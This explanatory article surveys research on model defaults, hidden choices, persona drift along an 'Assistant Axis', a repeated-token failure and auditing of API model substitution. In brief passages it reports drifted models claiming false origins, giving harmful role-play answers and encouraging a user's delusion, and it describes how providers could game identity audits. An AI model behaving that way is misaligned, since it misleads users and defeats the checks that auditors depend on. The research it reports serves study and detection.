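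*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later reported less favourable results for verbalized sampling. It compared ways of asking for as many answers as possible to simple questions and scored how much of the range of answers each one covered. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8%, and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Much of that gap came from the position of the instruction, since the plain request covered 76.3% when it was also placed in the system prompt. For Llama 8B, adding probabilities helped slightly in either position. The stated probabilities are probably not the main reason the method works. Having its earlier answers in context may be enough to make a model avoid them, as happened with GPT-4o when the digits it had already picked were in its context.

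Changing the prompt does not change the model's training, so the model must already have been able to tell the other coffee jokes. A model that tells the same joke in all 100 sessions may know hundreds, and the modal share does not measure how many. Measuring that range requires asking for lists, varying the wording or making more detailed requests.

Some of the variety may be permanently lost, though. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, by the paper's own measure. The remaining third could be answers the model can no longer produce, answers this prompt didn't elicit, or nonsense that makes a base model's output look varied. Fortier and colleagues cite work in which preference-tuned models could score higher than base models on diversity once the comparison accounted for quality.

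The larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the method as their smaller versions. More capable models may therefore have a wider gap between their usual answers and the answers they could give. Asking for five answers may help most with the models that give the most polished single answers.

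## What the answers show about the inside of the model

Comparing training stages can show when a habit arose, but not how the finished model produces it. Suppose two systems get the request "Think of a food" in many fresh sessions, and both answer pizza 70% of the time, sushi 20% and haggis 10% (invented figures). The first system picks a food at random with those odds before it writes anything, stores the choice in a hidden note, and builds a sentence around it. The second keeps no note and picks the food, with the same odds, only after writing "The food I've chosen is".

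No number of fresh sessions can tell the two apart. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if one of them predicts it better:

odds after seeing the answers = odds before × p(answers | note) ÷ p(answers | no note)

Both systems give any set of answers the same probability, so the fraction is always 1 and the odds never move.

A researcher can tell the two systems apart by stopping each one after "The food I've chosen is" and drawing the rest of the sentence ten times. The system with the note names the same food every time, while the system without one, if it picks pizza 70% of the time, does so in only about 3% of tests (0.7^10 is about 0.028). The researcher could also change the note from pizza to haggis and see whether the answer changes to match. Redrawing is less useful when one answer dominates. If pizza had a 99% share, the system without a note would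 also name it ten times in a row in about 90% of tests.

An ordinary language model can't work exactly like the system with the note. Its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, depend only on the text so far, and chance enters only when the software samples a token. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about a game in which a model had to choose secretly among ten options. Every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so no run had a secret choice of its own. Before its first word, a model can favour pizza, even very strongly, but it does so equally in every session (apart from rounding). If some sessions end with sushi, the difference comes from a sampled token. Reasoning models are an exception, because their hidden reasoning consists of sampled tokens and can serve as the note.

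### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game in which a chat model is asked to think of an object and a user tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. This could not happen if the model had picked an object at the start and kept to it. The researchers conclude that the model makes up its answers as it goes, and that each one only narrows the set of objects it might still name.

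They think a model likewise never commits to playing one character but keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, which they call a superposition. They take no position on whether the model represents these candidates internally. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a public web version of the game for students, in which the same history can lead to different objects.

If the model names different objects across repeats, it had no fixed choice, but naming the same object every time wouldn't show that it had one. If the answers so far describe a large grey animal with a trunk, even a player who had not thought of anything until then would say "elephant".

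Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a model could record its object in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models can now do this, but only if their earlier reasoning stays in context, and gpt-oss's reasoning normally doesn't.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested for a hidden choice without regenerating anything. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and then asked about one number, such as "Is it 4?", with 200 separate trials for each number. If a model holds one number x and answers honestly, it says yes to the question about i exactly when x is i. The chances of a yes must therefore add up to one:

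p(yes to 1) + p(yes to 2) + … + p(yes to 10) = 1

The sum was below 0.05 for eleven of the models, so they denied nearly every number, including whichever one they were supposed to have in mind. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 for the range 1 to 10, almost what an honest player would score. But its sum rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. The good score for 1 to 10 was therefore probably a coincidence, and a study that used only that range could easily have concluded that the model was holding a hidden number.

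In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model play a guessing game in which it supposedly chose one of ten numbers or ten objects in secret, then answered another model's questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which target it had chosen, so the question never appeared in the original game. The table shows how often the named target changed from one turn to the next.

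| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Objects | Objects, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | – | 23% | – |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

The models without reasoning ran at temperature zero, so sampling can't explain their changes. The most likely answer shifted as the transcript grew. Yet a judging model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's visible answers, so someone playing against it would have had no reason to suspect that the target was changing.

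A choice becomes stable once it is in the text. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the model gave about 99.9% of the answer probability to a choice that was already in its context and labelled as secret. The paper cautions that its experiment doesn't prove that models can't retain a hidden choice.

Asking the model is not a good substitute for these tests. In an example from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 says it is thinking of a secret five-letter word, then replies that it has no word stored when the user asks for complete honesty. The second answer may well be true, but it is generated text, like the first.

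### A choice before the first word

Chat models usually have much narrower defaults than base models, and this may affect when they settle on an answer. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) argue that post-trained models commit to a topic before writing anything. They wrote eight requests that left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 completions of each at temperature 1 from a base model and its chat version. For all eight requests, the chat model named fewer topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of its completions.

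These counts can't show when the model settled on a topic. A model that chose the noun only when it reached it, with a 95% probability of pizza, would produce an equally narrow spread. The researchers also used prefills, which are opening words inserted into the model's answer. They took "Haggis is" from the chat model's own answer to a request to describe haggis, then used it to begin answers to both that request and the open request about food. They drew ten continuations of each and measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain of the next token.

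The chat model was less certain after the open request in all eight cases, while the base model showed the opposite pattern. G. and Lindsey infer that the open request had already set the chat model up to write about some other food, and that the haggis opening conflicted with this.

A simpler explanation is that haggis is an unlikely answer to the open request, and unlikely words make a chat model less certain about what follows. The paper's own results support this. Surprising tokens raised the model's entropy, and so did shifting its activations towards the pattern that normally accompanies surprise. The prefill result therefore shows that the chat model had strong expectations about its answer, but not necessarily that it had a plan.

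Their third experiment changed the intermediate results that a model saves for each token and uses when processing later ones. After the model had written its answer, it had to judge whether researchers had supplied the opening (a prefill). G. and Lindsey replaced the saved results for the open request with those for the request about haggis. When the model had freely written about another food, this swap could make it wrongly report a prefill. The false report appeared in all eight domains for at least one timing of the swap, but a swap at the first generated token produced it in only five.

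The swap also worked the other way. In five domains, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that an unexpected opening was a prefill. After the researchers swapped in the results for the matching request, the probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

This is good evidence that the verdict depends on comparing the answer with what the model has stored about the user's message. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because the replacement request names haggis. The swap may have made the model process the conversation as if the user had asked for haggis, and an answer about pizza would then look wrong even if the model had planned nothing. A better test would use the saved results from a differently worded open request that usually leads to another food but doesn't name one.

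The findings limit the twenty-questions argument but don't overturn it. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, whereas a chat model leans so strongly towards one answer that regenerating its reply will often produce the same topic. But that lean is identical in every session, so if 45 of 50 answers are about pizza, the model can't have settled on pizza before the first word in those 45 sessions and on something else in the other five. Luo and colleagues tested chat models, and their targets still changed. Post-training seems to make a model favour one answer in general, which is different from fixing on an object for a particular game and keeping it.

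*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open model with the same lean in every run. The model gave the wrong answer, "walk", to a question in at least 85% of runs. A readout of its activations indicated "walk" before it had written any answer, even in the rare runs that ended correctly. The readout came from a system that answers questions about activations. Rephrasing those questions raised the system's success on a known case from 2 out of 16 to 11 out of 16, so internal measurements need checks, just as prompts do.

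There is also evidence that models plan words before writing them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that researchers found Claude plans rhyme words before completing a line of poetry. This is consistent with the argument about identical states, because part of the poem already exists by then and can differ between sessions.

### How a model treats its own text

G. and Lindsey also found that chat models' next-token predictions have unusually low entropy when the models continue their own replies. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text, equivalent to choosing among about 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens, respectively.

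Chat formatting explains part of the gap, but it also matters whether the model wrote the text itself. Five chat models each processed answers that all five had written to the same 20 questions, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 at around 70 billion. The base version of Llama did not show the effect. In OLMo 3 32B, it appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only in the assistant's turn, and preference tuning extended it to text outside that turn.

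This could matter for long conversations, where much of the transcript is the model's own replies. Each reply might make the model more certain about how to continue, which would help explain why its messages become narrower. However, the researchers did not test repeated messages, and most of their detailed experiments used one model that is now well behind the best models.

### A direction for the default character

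Sampling can show that a model normally answers as a helpful assistant, but not how easily it would stop doing so. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default character in the activations of three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They first made each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a hermit and a ghost. With five system prompts per role and 240 questions, this produced 1,200 answers per role. Another model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

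axis = average for the default assistant − average over the roles

They also ran a standard analysis to find the direction along which the roles differed most. This direction was similar to the axis, and the default assistant lay almost at one end of it, near roles such as reviewer and evaluator. Along the other main directions, the assistant was closer to the middle.

To find out whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues shifted the activations along it while the models answered. When Qwen was told to be an economist and the user asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After a shift away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Larger shifts made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. Shifts towards the assistant end made the models much less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a harmful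 character.

The default character also seems to predate post-training. The researchers applied axes from chat models to the corresponding base models, then had the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to". When the models were shifted towards the assistant end, their completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the original training text and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

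Sampling alone would miss some differences between models. Two models might both call themselves AI assistants in all of a hundred sessions, even if one needed a much smaller shift along the axis to claim a birthplace. Position on the axis doesn't determine behaviour by itself, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### When conversations leave the default

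Lu and colleagues then measured how the models' positions changed in conversations with simulated users. For each of four subjects, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position after that message, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near its default, while emotional confessions and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. Drift therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on momentum from earlier turns, although earlier turns also influence what the user says next.

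These results suggest a possible explanation for how Claude's conversations with itself ended. The copies often discussed their own nature, one of the subjects that caused drift, and some ended in a style like the mystical writing of Llama and Gemma. Each copy was also replying to another copy that might already have drifted. But Lu and colleagues didn't test Claude, and none of their four subjects resembles a series of bare greetings. A simple next experiment would be to measure an open model's position after each "hi".

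They also tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum position τ on the axis. If s is the current position and v is the axis, scaled to length one, then

new activations = old activations + (τ − s) × v, whenever s is below τ

The formula leaves the activations unchanged if the model is already close enough to the assistant end. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama with suitable settings, the limit reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. In one conversation, Qwen had encouraged a user who believed they were discovering a new kind of AI mind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the limit in place, the model expressed doubts. Since the messages were the same, this is good evidence that the drift contributed to the original replies.

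None of the three models was among the most capable, and the researchers did not test models with reasoning switched on. They acknowledge that representing the default character as a single direction is a simplification, because models may store part of it in other ways.

### Why long runs of one word can fail

Some models eventually produce unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat a single word many times. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to attention, the process that determines how much each earlier token influences the current one.

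Language models tend to give the first token in a text far more attention than its content justifies. Researchers call such a token an attention sink and think it helps models write fluently, because it absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere. In the models studied, an early layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in a later layer then give it unusually large activations, which attract attention in the layers that follow.

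In Llama 2, the early layer identifies the first token indirectly, by the fact that it can draw only on itself, while most other tokens can draw on different tokens before them. In a long run of one word, nearly all the earlier tokens are copies of that word, so the layer processes the latest copy almost as if it stood alone. Yona and colleagues prove that the latest copy and a lone token become indistinguishable to the layer as the run grows, if the text before the run stays the same length. The model then treats many of the repeated words as if each were the start of a text, which disrupts its normal processing.

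The researchers tested this explanation by switching off the neurons responsible, which greatly reduced the large activations for both the first token and the repeated ones. They also wrote a correction that keeps a key neuron at its normal level after the first token. In the examples they show, the correction prevented the unrelated text. It changed scores on standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

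The explanation has limits. Some words did not produce the effect in Llama 2, and the details of the early layer differed between models. It is also unclear why some of the unrelated text appears to come from training data. The models were fairly small and are now old.

Someone who saw only the outputs might have explained the failure differently, for example by saying that the model got bored with its task. They might also have connected it with the loops in which models repeat a phrase endlessly, although here the model stops repeating when it should continue. The mechanism shouldn't carry over directly to a hundred greetings in a chat, because the template's markers and the model's own replies separate each "hi" from the next.

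### What counts can support

Some conclusions don't require information about the inside of a model. Fresh sessions can show that a model tends to tell the atom joke under given conditions, or that a second model tells it less often.

Counts can also rule out an internal explanation that predicts a different spread of answers. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the sum of yes answers ruled out the idea that most models held a number in mind. A match with the prediction, such as GPT-4o's score of 1.085, is much less informative.

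Similar answers from two models make a shared cause more plausible, but researchers need training records or experiments on the training data to identify it.

A count of answers also cannot show that a model lacks something. The model may be skilled at a subject it rarely raises, or may produce other jokes when the prompt is reworded.

Claims about a stored plan or a particular circuit need evidence from inside the model, preferably from an intervention. Reading a plan from the activations shows that the information is present, and if changing it changes the answer accordingly, the model is using it. Normally, only the developer of a closed model can run these tests.

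Feelings are a harder case, because internal measurements may not settle the question either. When a model writes stories about loneliness after a hundred greetings, this shows that it tends to do so, not that it is lonely. Anthropic reports that Claude has internal patterns linked to particular words, that these can be active when Claude doesn't write the word, and that Claude can report on them. Researchers could use these patterns to check whether the concept of loneliness was active while the model wrote. But it would probably also be active in a model that was only writing a convincing lonely character. *J-Space*, a blog post about this research, concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

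## Recognising and tracking deployed models by their defaults

People who reach a model only through a website or an API can't examine its activations, but its answers can help them identify it. This is useful because many companies sell access to models they didn't build. Customers receive only text, so a seller could save money by running a cheaper model than the one they paid for. An auditor can check for this by looking at which answers the model favours, without knowing why it favours them, as long as the favourites are stable within a model and differ between models.

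### A random number, 100 times

Suppose a service claims to run a certain open model. An auditor asks it for a random number in 100 fresh sessions and does the same with a trusted copy of the model, the reference. The reference gives its favourite number 65 times, and the service gives that number 40 times (invented figures). If the two were the same model under the same settings, the best estimate of the number's true rate would be the pooled share, 105 out of 200, or 52.5%. The gap between two samples of 100 would then have a standard error of

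√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071

and the observed gap would be

z = (0.65 − 0.40) ÷ 0.071 ≈ 3.5

standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, only about once in 2,500 such comparisons. The auditor should choose the threshold for an alarm in advance. A 5% threshold would flag about five of every hundred honest services, so anyone checking many of them needs a stricter one.

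A swapped model is only one possible cause of the gap. If the reference gives 65% of its probability to the favourite and 5% to each of seven other numbers, raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.67 lowers the favourite to 40%. A new system prompt could have the same effect, as could quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The service might also run the advertised model for half of the requests and send the rest to a cheaper model that picks the favourite 15% of the time.

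### Comparing longer texts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the same reasoning to longer answers. Instead of looking for exact matches, the researchers counted the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. They then computed

distance = (average similarity within the reference's texts) + (average similarity within the service's texts) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

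If both sets of texts come from the same distribution, the distance between them should be close to zero. An auditor can control the false-alarm rate by repeatedly shuffling all the texts into two new sets and computing the distance each time. For a 5% rate, the auditor reports a difference only if the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

In simulations, five open models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, with an average of ten samples per fragment and at most 50 tokens per sample. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. In a separate experiment with 13 models, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

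In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and half precision, since running a model at either is normal. Eleven failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its texts looked less varied than Meta's, so the difference could come from a lower temperature rather than a different model. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that the company did not see the results before publication.

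### One word is enough

More recent tests use much shorter answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, gave 165 models ten small tasks, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, in four languages. Asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner accepted a model's claimed identity if the distance between two sets of answers fell below a threshold. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. For true claims, the test compared two halves of the same collection of answers, which is easier than comparing answers from two services. The median distance was 0.14 between halves of the same collection, 0.23 between different companies running the same model,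 and 0.46 between different models.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, went further and picked out the exact model from a list of 94. Each model had answered 96 questions, such as "Name a sound", about eight times. To identify an unknown model, the method gives every candidate on the list a score:

score = sum over the unknown model's answers of log[(n + 0.1) ÷ (N + 0.1 × V)]

Here n is how often the candidate gave that answer, N is the candidate's total number of recorded answers to the question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a candidate. Suppose V is 20 for the question about a smell, and two candidates have 8 recorded answers each. One answered "petrichor" six times and the other never did. The fractions are 0.61 and 0.01, so a single "petrichor" multiplies the odds of the first candidate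 over the second by 61.

| Questions, one answer each | Exact model identified | Correct family |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100% |

Models can be identified this way even if they converge on many of the same answers, as Jiang and colleagues described in *Artificial Hivemind*. Shared answers reveal little about identity, so the method relies more on unusual answers, which a model tends to repeat. When Parikh used only each model's most frequent answers, accuracy with forty questions fell from 92% to 76%. The method also has to choose a model from its list, so it would identify an unlisted model as its closest relative on the list.

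### An audit of 96 endpoints

Parikh then put the questions to 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter. Ninety-two matched the model they claimed to be, and the other four probably had different causes:

- An endpoint offering Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4, with Maverick 91st out of 94. It named itself Gemma in two of three answers. Models split text into tokens differently, and its bills showed exactly Gemma's token counts. The provider maintained that it was serving Meta's official release, without addressing the counts. The endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter.
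- A Kimi K2.5 endpoint matched the older Kimi K2. Three other companies' copies of K2.5 did the same with reasoning turned off, so this was probably the right model under a different setting.
- A Mistral Small 3.2 endpoint, run by the model's own developer, matched a newer Mistral model in two of three rounds. The developer may have been serving the newer model, or a fixed 12-token addition to every message may have changed the answers.
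- A DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint matched a Qwen model in one round and a Grok model in two. Its token counts fit DeepSeek, and the case remains unresolved.

Unofficial resellers may be much less reliable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 services that resell access to closed models without disclosing how they obtain it, and 187 research papers that had used them. Eleven of 24 endpoints at three of these services failed an identification test that used specially written prompts instead of minimal ones. A researcher who collected jokes through such a service could attribute one model's defaults to another.

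### Honest services that fail

Providers often change the instructions and settings around a model, and these changes can make a test flag the right model as the wrong one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, using a test much like the random-number example. They collected 50 answers to each of five multiple-choice questions and compared them with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service. For the four models they studied most closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents.

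Next, they kept the model the same and changed its instructions. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits when a system prompt asked for lowercase answers or for JSON, a data format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. The failed audits correctly detected that the answers had changed, but they would mislead a customer who wanted to know only which model was running.

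Finding the nearest known model is a less strict test than checking whether two distributions are identical. Parikh tested 14 models with 31 questions, each asked four times. The method identified all of them without a system prompt, 94% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 91% with a persona called Ava. However, it can't remove text added around the user's message. OpenRouter billed a one-line question to Grok 4.7 as 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, so something adds a long text before the question.

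An auditor can also accept a range of ordinary settings in advance, but this makes real substitutions harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted the test by Gao and colleagues to tolerate 16 to 19 configurations. With 200 requests, the adapted test never detected a service that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model.

The company's own method calculates how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still very improbable. Changed settings tend to shift all the answers, while partial substitution adds a few outliers. In 13 of 16 cases, the method caught 10% substitution in at least 69% of audits. In one case, where the substitute was an older Qwen model, it caught none. The method requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't check closed models. The comparison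 with the older test deserves some caution because it comes from the company that built the new one.

### Relatives and rehearsed answers

Closely related models are the hardest to tell apart. When Parikh used all 96 questions, every remaining error was between members of the same family. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and an open Qwen model were each other's nearest match. Bruckner had found that their answers were about as similar as two halves of one model's answers. Palmyra may well derive from Qwen, but similar answers can't prove it. Further training can also hide a known relationship, since an Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

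A dishonest provider who knows the test questions could send them to the genuine model, put the expected answers in a hidden prompt, or train a cheaper model to imitate those answers. Bruckner argues that auditors can reword everyday questions endlessly, and that a model that imitated the answers to all of them would practically be the original. The second claim seems too strong, because naming the right colours at the right rates takes much less ability than solving hard problems. Neither Bruckner nor Parikh tested a provider that tries to cheat. Still, random sets of forty questions identified the exact model 89% to 94% of the time, so auditors could probably keep some questions secret without losing much accuracy.

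Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also found that methods using only text are weak against subtle or adaptive changes. They suggest secure hardware that can prove which model it is running, though providers would have to agree to install it.

### Following a service over time

Auditors can also compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes hourly requests to 189 endpoints over more than four months, which revealed 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of these changes affected open models, which customers might expect to be stable because the weights are public. Two of the companies involved, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not give details, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

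That method needs the probabilities of possible next tokens, which many services don't reveal. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use only the output text in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts where two next tokens are tied as the most likely. At a low temperature, even a slight change in the model can make it pick one of the two nearly every time. The researchers report costs 30 times lower than with existing methods.

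Fixed questions can also show whether defaults change between named versions. The 94 models in *Forty Questions* include 14 Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5, and the high accuracy with 96 questions means versions usually differ enough to tell apart. The defaults of a single version seem fairly stable. For 14 models from various companies, the most common answer was the same on 89% of questions in runs made weeks to three months apart. Two halves of one day's answers agreed on 84%, though each half contained fewer samples.

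### Where the goblins came from

Fixed questions can miss habits that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that was discovered through complaints and staff reports. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overly familiar in conversation, and a researcher who had seen several mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

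Outsiders would have struggled to measure this rise. If the word had previously appeared in one answer in 10,000 (an invented rate), they would have needed about 96,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level.

The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and the company found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT applied through a system prompt. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. Outsiders could have found a difference that large by sampling each personality separately, and might reasonably have attributed it to the system prompt.

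OpenAI could also examine the training. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same tasks. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet as training went on, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The company thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own answers as examples for later training. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

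This is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins and that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting. It is weaker evidence that the reward alone started the habit, because OpenAI doesn't report training a copy of the model without the reward. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but its account includes no figures for later models.

GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention these creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction. Anyone who sampled Codex with this instruction in place might have found hardly any goblins and concluded that new training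 had removed the habit, although the model's weights had not changed.
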